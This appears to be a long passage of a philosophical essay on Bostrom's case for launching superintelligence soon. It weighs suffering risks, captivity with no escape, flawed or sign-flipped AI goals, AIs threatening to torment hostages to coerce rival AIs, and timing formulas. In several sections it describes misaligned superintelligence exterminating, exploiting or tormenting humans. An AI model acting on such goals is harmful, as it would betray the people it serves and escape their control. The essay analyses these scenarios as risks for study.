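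Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and people often reject an unfamiliar offer before they have thought about it. But some people surely mean it when they say an ordinary lifespan is enough, and the launch-or-never rule applies to them too. If extra years are worth nothing to a person with 40 years left, only an improvement in those 40 years can justify any risk. They should accept a risk of up to 50% if superintelligence would make those years twice as good, and up to 20% if it would make them a quarter better.

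## The case that a singularity could leave a person worse off than dead

Bostrom's models do not include a failed launch that leaves people alive and miserable. Much other writing on superintelligence also treats extinction as the worst case. Sotala and Gloor (2017) object in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that people commonly believe an individual can suffer a fate worse than death, and argue that a civilization could suffer a fate worse than extinction.

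For one person, the argument has four premises:

1. Some lives are worse than death for the person living them.
2. Technology that can repair and prolong a life can also prolong or intensify suffering.
3. After a singularity, a person could be in the power of a superintelligence, or of people who control one, with no way to escape or die.
4. Some agent would have a motive to give people such lives, or some process would lead to them by accident.

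If all four can be true of the same person at the same time, a singularity could leave that person worse off than dead. It does not follow from this bad-outcome claim that the whole gamble is worse than death.

### Fates worse than death, for one person and for everyone

The evidence is strongest for the premise that some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite the survey of Philadelphia inpatients, but they overstate it by counting answers of "equal to death" as "worse than death". Voluntary euthanasia, which several countries allow, is better evidence because the people who choose it are judging a condition they already live with.

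Sotala and Gloor extend the idea from persons to civilizations with a chart, simplified here.

| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Everyone | A thinner ozone layer | Extinction | A global hellscape |

Bostrom included a "hellish" level in a similar chart in 2013 but gave no concrete example. Sotala and Gloor think there are plausible examples. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.

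An s-risk concerns the total amount of suffering, which can be very large even when the risk to each individual is tiny. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁶ sufferers, roughly 100,000 times the number of humans ever born. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the 10²⁵ would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of the sufferers. Conversely, a prisoner tortured for centuries suffers a fate worse than death even if everyone else is flourishing.

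The two standpoints come closer to agreeing in what Sotala and Gloor call a net suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. They give a happy life a value of +1 and an unhappy one −1. If 60% of lives are unhappy, a person equally likely to live any of them has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than death if death counts as 0.

### What better medicine could do to a captive

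The human body has always limited torture, because victims lose consciousness, die or need time to recover. The medicine Bostrom hopes for would loosen these limits. If doctors can regrow lost neurons and reverse ageing, a captor with the same tools could heal a victim's injuries and start again. Sotala and Gloor add that future technology might create states of mind worse than anything a human brain can now produce.

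One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to Bostrom's decision to set "arcane" matters aside. The reader wrote that fates worse than death happen every day, and that the medical powers Bostrom imagines would make it possible to inflict far worse ones. The objection seems right, since a physically healthy human captive is very different from the digital minds and simulations that Bostrom wanted to leave out.

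At a quality weight of −0.5, the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom expects after a successful launch would be worth −700 good years. The low death rate behind that figure would increase the harm of a bad outcome in the same proportion as the benefit of a good one.

People adapt to hardship, but only to a degree. Sotala and Gloor describe a study of slum residents in Calcutta who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad that he would soon have a job at a bakery. On average, though, people never fully recover their earlier well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost to well-being from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. Anyone who could rewire a brain might also be able to remove its capacity to adapt.

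They could equally remove its capacity to suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that respond to "gradients of bliss", so that a setback makes them slightly less happy but never causes pain. The premise about technology is therefore very likely true, but it concerns only what people or machines would be able to do.

### No way out

How bad a life can become depends heavily on whether the person can leave it. People can cut a bad period short by emigrating, quitting a job or refusing life-prolonging treatment, but if they have no way out, the loss keeps growing.

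Even under the worst tyrannies of the past, some subjects fled abroad, some guards took bribes, and every tyrant eventually died. With advanced AI, machines could replace the guards, rejuvenation could keep the ruler alive, and there might be nowhere to flee. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely way for one to form. They hope that a singleton with good values would prevent suffering everywhere, but if its values were bad, its victims would have nobody else to turn to.

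Four speakers whose arguments are broken down in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper on AI risk, argued that humans could not control, negotiate with or contest a far more intelligent AI, and that this would expose people to manipulation and abuse.

A person suffering after a singularity might not be able to die. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to prevent deaths from suicidal depression, which would greatly benefit people who could recover. But a system able to prevent every such death could also keep a captive alive while someone deliberately made them suffer. A digital mind would have even less control over whether it died, since anyone with a backup could restart it. This is also a reason to hesitate over cryonics, because frozen people can't check what the world is like before others revive them.

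None of this makes it likely that people in someone else's power would suffer. Babies are entirely in their parents' power, and most parents look after them well. A superintelligence that cared about people could guarantee everyone's right to leave more reliably than any court does now. Having no way out makes a bad life much worse, but the argument is incomplete without a reason why anyone's life would be bad.

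### People who use AI to rule others

The most familiar explanation is that people with AI would use it against people without it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the most powerful AIs will probably be built for states that want more influence, and will serve those states' interests rather than humanity's. States that do not put power first are likely to lose it to those that do. On this view, even an AI that does exactly what its owners want could cause a catastrophe.

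Rulers have often wanted other people to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point to the gladiator fights of ancient Rome, where some fighters were convicted criminals, and to the many people today who think criminals deserve severe pain. They also describe Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that punished "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture and kidnapped, drugged or killed people who tried to leave. They write that with advanced technology, a society could keep criminals and other undesirables alive indefinitely to go on punishing them.

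The desire to punish is more worrying than sadism, because far more people share it and they can think of it as justice. A government that wanted its enemies to suffer, and could keep them alive for as long as it liked, would have no natural stopping point. The danger would fall mainly on dissidents, members of hated groups and the losing side in a war, while an obedient subject might live quite comfortably.

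### Almost the right values

An AI could also give people terrible lives while trying to help them. Philosophers call a future a "flawed realization" if the AI's goals are close to human values but contain a mistake that spoils the result. Sotala and Gloor argue that a small change to a recipe for utopia might cause much more suffering than a superintelligence whose goals had nothing to do with ours. An AI whose goal is to cover the planet with solar panels has no reason to keep people alive, but one whose goal is to fill the world with human lives will do so even if it has misunderstood what makes a life good.

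A case from Victorian London illustrates the danger. Some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women "lascivious" dreams, and they thought preventing such dreams mattered more than preventing the pain. An AI that learned its values from those people could have enforced the same priority on everyone, for ever.

For a self-interested person, the most relevant mistake may be one about death. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximize the number of years people live, the quantity in Bostrom's simplest model. Every year of life would count as a gain, however miserable, so the AI would keep people alive even against their will. Bostrom doesn't recommend this goal, but the example shows how an apparently kind instruction could leave people in lives they aren't able to end.

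A singularity could leave a person worse off than dead even if the AI's goal contained no mistake. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that aligning AI with the flawed values societies hold today could amplify their moral blind spots and make them permanent. The paper's announcement highlights uncontrolled AI whose values do not prioritize preventing suffering.

A more dramatic possibility is that a fault reverses the sign of an AI's goal. If the AI stores a full description of what humans value, V, and the fault makes it maximize −V, it will try to bring about whatever people find worst. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, has proposed that designers never give an AI such a full description, so that it can't work out which futures are worse than death. The drawback is that it also couldn't work out which futures are best.

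We don't know how often a near miss would be this bad. Human values include a strong dislike of suffering, so an AI that got most of them right would probably get that one right too. Sotala and Gloor also think it is much easier to give an AI goals that rule out vast suffering than to get all of human values right. They suggest a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails its safety checks. Near misses are a good reason for such safeguards, but they don't show that a slightly flawed utopia would usually contain vast suffering.

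### Threats between powerful agents

An AI could also threaten people with a fate worse than death to gain leverage over another AI. Suppose one AI protects people and a second wants the resources that the first controls. The second could threaten to torment people, real or simulated, unless the first gives way. People would be useful as hostages only because the first AI cares about them.

Sotala and Gloor note that this complicates their own proposal, because rival AIs could create suffering to coerce an AI whose fallback goal was to reduce it. They recommend more research in game theory and decision theory on how to prevent this.

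A successful threat never has to be carried out, and a protector that never gives in leaves its rivals less reason to make threats. Two very capable agents should be able to find a bargain that leaves both better off than a fight would. But a threatener may hurt some hostages to make its next threat believable, and either side may misjudge how far the other will go. If humans direct the AIs, hatred may lead to cruelty that serves no bargaining purpose. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that morality evolved to help people cooperate within their own group and fight other groups.

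It is less clear why a threatener would target people alive today. A threatener needs many victims the protector cares about, and simulated people might take far fewer resources to create than living people would to capture. A threatener would have reason to choose living people mainly if the protector valued them above all others.

### Cheap copies

If engineers can copy a human mind into a computer, they can run as many copies as they have hardware for. Philosophers dispute whether a person would survive as one of those copies, but anyone who would has a selfish interest in how people treat the copies.

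Bostrom has imagined an economy in which most minds are copies of human brains that work all the time. Sotala and Gloor report his warning that nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious or unhappy ones worked harder, competition would favour them. He compares such a life to running on a steep treadmill for more than 49 years, with no break until death. The economist Robin Hanson expects these workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being.

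Copies could also suffer as research subjects. A superintelligence studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives an example without malice. An imaginary company, OpenMind, exposes its AI, Emma, to social exclusion, desperation and bereavement during training because it has to check that she will behave well under stress. If Emma is conscious, she suffers in each of these tests.

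The people responsible might not realize they were hurting anyone. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that billions or even trillions of sentient AIs could work without relief if people mistake them for unfeeling software. Companies might run distressing simulations for purposes as trivial as marketing or customer service, and could alter the AIs' memories without their consent.

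These warnings are strong about artificial minds in general, but most of those minds would not be people now alive. A particular person faces this danger only if someone scans their brain or reconstructs their mind from records. The incentive to use human copies as workers may also be temporary. A copy of an accountant includes a whole personality that the work does not require, and once engineers can build a simpler program that does the accounts better, they have no commercial reason to run the copy.

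### Why would anyone bother?

The main objection to this argument is that tormenting people serves little purpose. Keeping someone alive in misery takes energy, equipment and attention, and an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people would get nothing in return. *Why They Disagree* found twelve speakers who argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, partly because most possible goals don't include humans. Such an AI might kill people because they were in its way or because it could use the matter in their bodies. If neither applied, it could leave them alone. The first outcome is no worse than death, and the second might be close to an ordinary life.

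The objection also applies to human rulers. One reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the economic case for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. Slave traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic because plantation owners wanted their labour, and machines later reduced the demand for forced work. The writer B. West, quoted by Sotala and Gloor, argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They tolerate factory farming because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and the same desire for efficiency could end the suffering if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Similarly, a ruler with robots would have little use for human servants.

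Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, either. People who shape the future will mostly aim for things they regard as good, so they are more likely to make it pleasant on purpose than horrible on purpose. West concedes that the efficiency argument is not decisive, since efficiency could also lead to simulated game worlds full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt.

History suggests a limit to the objection, because indifference is dangerous to those who are useful. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a misaligned superintelligence to the European powers that divided Africa among themselves. They were largely indifferent to local societies and values, but they still extracted labour and resources for their own industries. Factory farming follows the same pattern, and people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

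Whether humans would be useful to a superintelligence is therefore crucial. They might be useful for a while, as workers until there were enough robots, or as research subjects. These uses would probably not last, since a very capable AI might find better substitutes within a few years. The objection therefore succeeds against the scenario in which an indifferent AI torments people for centuries. It is much weaker against scenarios involving a ruler, a flawed benefactor or a hostage-taker, because each of them would have a reason to want people in particular.

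### The wish to dominate

In a comment on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cousin_it, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued that the paper neglects the possibility that large numbers of people end up in inescapable servitude. Cousin_it considers this a typical result of attempts at alignment that narrowly fail, and thinks one version seems increasingly likely, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and rule over the powerless for ever.

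When another reader raised the economic objection, cousin_it replied that the issue was powerful people's desire to feel socially dominant, not economics. As a child, cousin_it had visited a restaurant with waiters and felt that being served was partly "an ugly dominance ritual". Kings who make their subjects call them "Your Majesty" want the same thing in a stronger form. This is a good answer to the claim that machines would make servants pointless, because a robot that carries plates more cheaply than a waiter still cannot satisfy someone who wants to be served by a person.

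Someone had earlier suggested to cousin_it that human nature includes some altruism, so at least a few powerful people would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. Cousin_it answered that human nature includes other urges too, and asked why most people would end up in the preserves and not in a place run by somebody less kind. Another reader compared this to how people treat animals, which are also powerless, and asked how widely veganism had caught on. The comparison supports the point about usefulness more than the point about dominance, because most people who eat meat want the meat and have no wish to dominate the animals.

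Other readers doubted that a wish for status would lead to misery. One argued that in a world of extreme abundance, a ruler would have to make people's lives painful deliberately, which requires actively wanting to harm the poor, a much stronger motive than enjoying the signs of inequality in today's economy. The same reader added that many people who play Minecraft with unlimited powers do not torture its villagers. Another replied that they had tortured the villagers, and that plenty of people like them could not be trusted with such power over real people.

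A third answer was that most rulers would be selfish without being cruel. This reader imagined a tech executive as God-Emperor of a luxurious utopia, where everyone lives for ever and has been brainwashed to feel grateful. The reader thought this would not be ideal but would still be vastly better than a world with death and suffering. Asked for something darker, cousin_it suggested that rulers might force people to fight wars for show, breed them selectively, sell them to each other or alter their minds so that they loved to serve. Cousin_it admitted having no specific picture in mind, but was convinced that absolute power over others would turn out dark.

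I would not want any of these lives, but some of them may be better than death. Bowing to an emperor is humiliating, but a person might reasonably accept it for centuries of health. People whose minds were altered to love their servitude might feel very happy, so the objection to that future is that they lack freedom, or that the original person may not have survived. A ruler who enjoys dominance has a reason to keep people around, but can enjoy it without making them miserable. Their lives would be worse than death only if the ruler were also cruel, vindictive or careless.

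Some rulers would surely be cruel, and the number of rulers matters. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives every living human a planet or galaxy to run, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners inflict widespread cruelty. A single world ruler might be kind, in which case nobody would suffer in this way, but nobody could escape a cruel one. With many rulers, some would almost certainly be cruel, though people could avoid them if they were free to move.

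An enforceable right to leave would therefore be worth more to a self-interested person than a promise that rulers will be good. It would protect most people now alive from most cruel rulers, though not minds that an owner created in secret. But someone would have to enforce it against people with absolute power in their own territory.

### Competition, instability and loss of purpose

People who fear what their own lives would be like after a singularity may worry that the world will change too fast to follow, that they will always be competing, or that nothing they do will matter. Most are probably not picturing torture. Chalmers wrote that people might be miserable in an age of great scientific progress.

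Competition can make people worse off even when nobody wants it to. Sotala and Gloor draw on the writer Scott Alexander, who describes races in which people have to give up some of what they value or lose to those who do. For example, nearly everyone would gain if all countries halved their armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to go first. After a singularity, people might similarly feel forced to work longer hours, alter their brains or hand more decisions to machines, because anyone who refused would fall behind. Bostrom's treadmill is an extreme version of this. A person with enough income to stay out of the race would lose much less.

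*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the loss of purpose "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. It arises when AI becomes better than humans at all meaningful activities, leaving people safe and materially comfortable but without purpose. The survey treats this risk separately from suffering risks. It suggests that societies could set artificial limits on AI to keep humans relevant, or that people might find new kinds of purpose in working with AI.

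Material comfort may not be enough to prevent this. Sotala and Gloor cite research that links people's overall satisfaction with their lives to material prosperity, but links their everyday feelings more to autonomy, respect and being able to count on others in an emergency. So a rich person whom nobody needed could rate their life highly in a survey and still feel bad most days.

How much a person would lose depends on what they live for. If a machine proves a theorem first, it defeats the aim of someone who wanted to be the first to prove it, but machines doing things first would not defeat a person's desire to bring up a child or see their friends. People still play chess decades after computers began to beat the world champion. Williams feared that very long lives would exhaust the desires that make people want to go on living. AI could make some of those desires pointless much earlier,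 without weakening others.

Few people would call a life without purpose worse than death. Aimlessness can turn into severe depression, which can be unbearable, but a successful superintelligence should be able to treat it. For most people, losing their purpose would lower the quality weight of a year of life without bringing it near zero.

That can still make the singularity a bad deal. On Bostrom's figures and his 3% discount rate, a person with 40 ordinary years ahead should refuse even a launch with no risk of death if life afterwards would be less than about 56% as good as life now. Without discounting, the threshold falls to about 3%, because the person would have 35 times as many years to make up for the loss. An impatient person therefore has a selfish reason to care about competition and purpose, even if they are certain nobody will ever torture them.

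## The case for counting future generations

If a failed launch killed everyone, it would also prevent all future lives. The arguments so far place no value on those lives because they cover only people who are already alive. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what is at stake, since the people who might live in the future could vastly outnumber the living.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for counting future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), 23 years before he compared superintelligence to risky surgery. He argues that every delay in developing advanced technology forgoes enormous value, but that anyone who accepts this should care far more about safety than speed.

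### What a second of delay costs

Stars radiate energy into empty space. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with worthwhile lives, so each moment before humanity spreads beyond Earth wastes resources that could have supported someone.

Bostrom estimates the number of lives lost to delay by considering the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ of them. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

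Readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious can use Bostrom's second estimate, which counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. This is a tiny fraction of the first figure, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

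The argument assumes that these lives would be good. It also assumes that a person's happiness does not count for less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the last two assumptions can be relaxed a little, but heavy discounting would defeat the argument. At the 3% yearly rate in his 2026 models, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a life today. But those models describe how impatient people are about their own futures, and that impatience is no reason to care less about strangers born later.

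### Why safety comes before speed

Utilitarians want to bring about as much well-being as possible. They might conclude from these figures that humanity should develop technology as fast as it can, since a single second saved would be worth trillions of lives. Bostrom argues that this is a mistake, because it ignores the risk that humanity never spreads through space at all.

Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could cause today would probably last years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

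Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Suppose humanity could fill the supercluster for a billion years. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or 10 million years. A delay of 10 million years would lose at most that much. If the future would last longer, an even longer delay would be worthwhile.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Later writers took up this conclusion more than his point about delay. According to a forum glossary entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase today usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing so badly.

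None of this supports stopping technology for good. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. A permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore count as an existential catastrophe if humanity had no other way to reach other stars.

### What Bostrom said in 2003 about people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because each living person loses about 40 years of life. Bostrom compares this loss to other great tragedies, such as world poverty and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not automatically outrank everything else.

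He adds that some people alive today might survive that long, because of a technological singularity or a breakthrough against ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, because technology forecasts have such a poor record. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years with greatly expanded abilities could be astronomically valuable to a person.

Bostrom points out that a galaxy's worth of resources might add little to one person's well-being, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he argues that future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that the added benefit of these might not shrink as quickly as the added benefit of money does.

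If future generations don't count, someone with a person-affecting view has two aims that can conflict. Humanity must survive, and the people alive now must get the technology before they die of old age. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person would have to balance these dangers, while a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety. His 2026 argument for moving fast develops the same point, but explores the person-affecting view instead of the utilitarian one.

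The standpoints can disagree about ordinary policies. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his 2014 book that faster progress in computer hardware is bad, on balance, from the impersonal perspective, because machine intelligence would arrive sooner and its builders could rely more on brute force and less on understanding.

### The 55-year-old's choice

The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* illustrates the conflict with the question of whether a 55-year-old should want developers to activate AGI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years, with a 1% risk. If it goes well, AGI would cure ageing and give everyone a joyful life.

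According to the post, the coin flip may make selfish sense. Waiting gives this person perhaps 15 to 50 more years and almost no chance of living to 125. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for a successful launch, activating AGI today gives 700 years on average, compared with about 30 for waiting. But for someone impatient enough to discount future years at a 3% rate, both options are worth about 16 years.

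For someone who counts future generations, waiting is clearly better. It raises the chance that humanity survives AGI from 50% to 99%, and a 70-year delay is short compared with the length of the future. Other disasters could cause extinction in the meantime, but if that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's overall chance of survival is still about 92%. The risk would have to reach nearly 1% a year before not waiting was equally good.

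A commenter replied that this is a conflict between people who care about the long-term future and people who don't, rather than between altruists and egoists. Bostrom's formula supports this. If the average living person has a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, they can expect about 274 years of life by waiting and 700 by activating AGI today. A perfectly unselfish person who cared only about the living would therefore also choose to activate it today.

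Some purely selfish people should also prefer the later launch, in agreement with those who speak for future generations. For example, a ten-year-old with an even chance of reaching 80 can expect about 693 extra years from the later launch, plus a normal life until then, which together exceed the 700 from launching earlier.

The post says that a serious risk of vast suffering could change a selfish person's mind, but that some people may expect to notice such an outcome coming and kill themselves in time. That is a poor safeguard against a system that could prevent people from dying.

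### Binder's rule for when to launch

Most real decisions would involve a range of possible launch dates. Binder (2021) models deployment risk to find the date that gives humanity the best chance of realizing its potential, comparing two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable position. A transition risk comes from the step that would end the vulnerability, here the launch of a superintelligence that could protect people from other threats.

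Let λ be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and s(t) the chance that a launch after t years goes well. The chance that humanity survives until the launch and then succeeds is

e^(−λt) × s(t)

Waiting helps as long as s grows by a larger fraction each year than λ. The right time to launch is when the two are equal:

s′(t)/s(t) = λ

If the risk of a failed launch falls at a continuous rate r, the rule is to launch when that risk has dropped to λ/(λ + r). In Binder's example, the background extinction risk (λ) is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the threshold is about 1%.

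Under the rule, waiting for ever is the best choice only if the background risk can fall towards zero. If the risk stays above some fixed level, extinction is certain eventually, and any gamble is better than that. Binder's model also assigns the same value to every successful future, whether mediocre or wonderful, and leaves out outcomes full of suffering.

Binder warns that selfish actors would use a higher λ, because they care about the survival of themselves, their ideas or their descendants, all of which face more danger than humanity as a whole. Under the rule, an actor with a λ of 2.5%, the death rate Bostrom assumes for an average person, would launch at a risk of about 19%. A government that saw a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at about 9%.

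Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. Suppose the launch risk is 25% and a leader who will launch at 19% is still waiting. If a new technique cuts the risk to 15%, the leader launches at once, and humanity faces a 15% risk when careful actors would have waited until it was 1%. Without the technique, the leader would have launched at 19% about two and a half years later, so the technique does harm only if someone would have used that time to restrain the leader.

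### The timing formula for humanity

Bostrom originally planned to study the best launch date from the impersonal perspective too, but he put this off for future work that he says might never get done. The calculations below are new and use the formula from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

For humanity, m₀ and m₁ can stand for the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than the launch, before and after a successful launch, instead of one person's risk of death. Assume that m₀ is 0.1% and that a successful launch removes this risk, so m₁ is zero. As before, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

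The expression in brackets is then 0.2 × 0.1064/0.001, or about 21.3. Its logarithm is 3.06, and dividing by r (0.105) gives a wait of 29 years.

| Whose survival | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average person | 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Humanity, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |
| Humanity, main case | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
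| Humanity, in a safer world | 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |

In the main case, humanity's chance of surviving is 96% if it waits 29 years and 81% if it waits eight months. But the longer wait, though better for humanity, would reduce a person's life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 692 by Bostrom's formula.

The contrast between eight months and 29 years is somewhat exaggerated, because the eight-month figure treats an average of 40 remaining years as a death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is only about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are young. Using that rate in the formula gives an average person a best wait of roughly a decade, which is still much less than 29 years. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in 29 years.

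Nobody knows the background risk. *Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's suggestion that Bostrom underestimates it. Astronomers see no sign of civilizations spreading through space, so something may usually stop them. Hostile AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because it would probably spread visibly too. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, other dangers may be worse than they look, and humanity should wait less before building superintelligence. But it may instead lie in our past, since the origin of life could be extremely rare.

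Speed can also help future generations directly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk at first.

A long pause might also become a permanent ban. If a 29-year pause had more than about a 15% chance of doing so, and a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, launching after eight months would be better even for future generations. The interests of future people are a strong reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer and someone eventually launches it.

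### When everyone shares the same fate

A 50% chance that everyone dies gives each person the same risk as the certain death of a random half of humanity, but the two leave very different futures. In the first case, everyone lives or dies together, so there is a 50% chance that nobody is left to have children. In the second, 4 billion people survive, about as many as were alive in 1974. They would be grieving and might struggle to keep society running, but they could recover. If F people would otherwise live in the future, the first case prevents F/2 of those lives on average, while the second prevents almost none unless the survivors fail to recover.

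People who care about their friends and family might even prefer the first option. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one bereaved, while one that kills half of humanity leaves the survivors to mourn about half of the people they love. The correlation can therefore make the risk easier for living people to accept, even though it makes the risk so bad for the future.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appealed to future generations to argue against Bostrom. Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance that AI kills everyone as equivalent to an AI that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. The reader concluded that the first option must be horrifying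 too.

Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. He added that the second deal would produce extreme inequality, which some people consider bad in itself. His reply explains part of the horror, but it does not justify the gamble. A natural plague certain to kill 97% of people would still be less bad for the future than one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

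### Whether possible people have a claim on us

Many people believe that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. If a couple decides not to have a child, no child exists who could complain. On this view, human extinction harms the people who die but not those who would have been born later, because they never exist.

The view has implausible implications for more ordinary choices. In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom explains that almost any action with large effects on the future also changes who will be born, because different sperm will fertilize different eggs. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons a town in 300 years. Under a safer policy, different couples would have met over those centuries and other people would live in the town. The victims would never have existed, so as long as their lives are worth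 living, the careless policy did not make them worse off, and a strict person-affecting view implies that there was nothing wrong with it.

Defenders can revise the view to say that whoever exists in the future deserves decent treatment, but nobody has to create them. Under this version, the careless burial is wrong, and there is still nothing wrong with a world where nobody is born. The revised view is coherent, and a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that it isn't selfish either. Some people who hold it devote much of their lives to helping others.

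Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum LessWrong, was much harsher in the same discussion. He compared Bostrom's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it, and called this "deeply sociopathic". He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Suppose people in 1800 with 30 years left to live had been offered a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. The gamble would have given each of them an expected 70 years, so by Bostrom's simplest rule they should have taken it. Probably nobody born since would then have existed.

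Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, where several moral theories each have some influence. His earlier papers had focused on the impersonal perspective, which he considered even further from how governments behave. Voters and politicians care little about people who might be born thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners alive today.

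Habryka objected that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if the living stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on long-term problems than on comforts for today's citizens, and often leave their successors large debts. Habryka agreed that people don't care about future generations as much as their own, but said this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

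Habryka's distinction matters more, because even a very small concern for the future can change the decision. Suppose 10¹⁶ people, a tiny fraction of even Bostrom's smaller estimate, could each live for 70 years in the future. A person choosing between AGI today and AGI in 70 years would be roughly indifferent if they gave each of those lives one hundred-thousandth of the weight of a present life. If they gave those lives any more weight, they should wait.

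People alive today may also want humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, criticized Bostrom for leaving out wishes such as for one's children to be happy or for the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes because existing people hold them. Bostrom agreed that people have them, but thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. Counting these wishes would favour a later launch than his models do, though they could never make extinction as bad as the loss of trillions of future lives.

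### Whether anyone can predict that far ahead

A commenter on the 55-year-old's choice argued that people are very bad at predicting anything more than about 20 years away, so even those who care about the distant future should ignore all but one of the later generations. This is a sensible rule for most policies, since nobody in 1826 could have made useful plans for today's internet.

Extinction is unusual, as Habryka noted, because its long-term effects are easy to predict. If everyone dies, there will be no countries or people in 500 years. It is much harder to know which policies make extinction less likely, and a well-meant pause might raise the risk.

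Counting just one future generation is enough to favour waiting over activating AGI today. Suppose that generation is the same size as today's population and its members are young when AGI arrives 70 years from now. On Bostrom's assumptions, activating AGI today gives a present and a future person 700 years each, or 1,400 in total. Waiting gives the present person 274 years and the future person 1,386, or 1,660 in total.

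A better objection is that humanity may not last long even if it survives this danger. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, high risk in later centuries makes those centuries worth less today. If every century carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries from the start of any century it reached. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then add a hundredth of that, or ten years, to humanity's expected future, compared with Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years.

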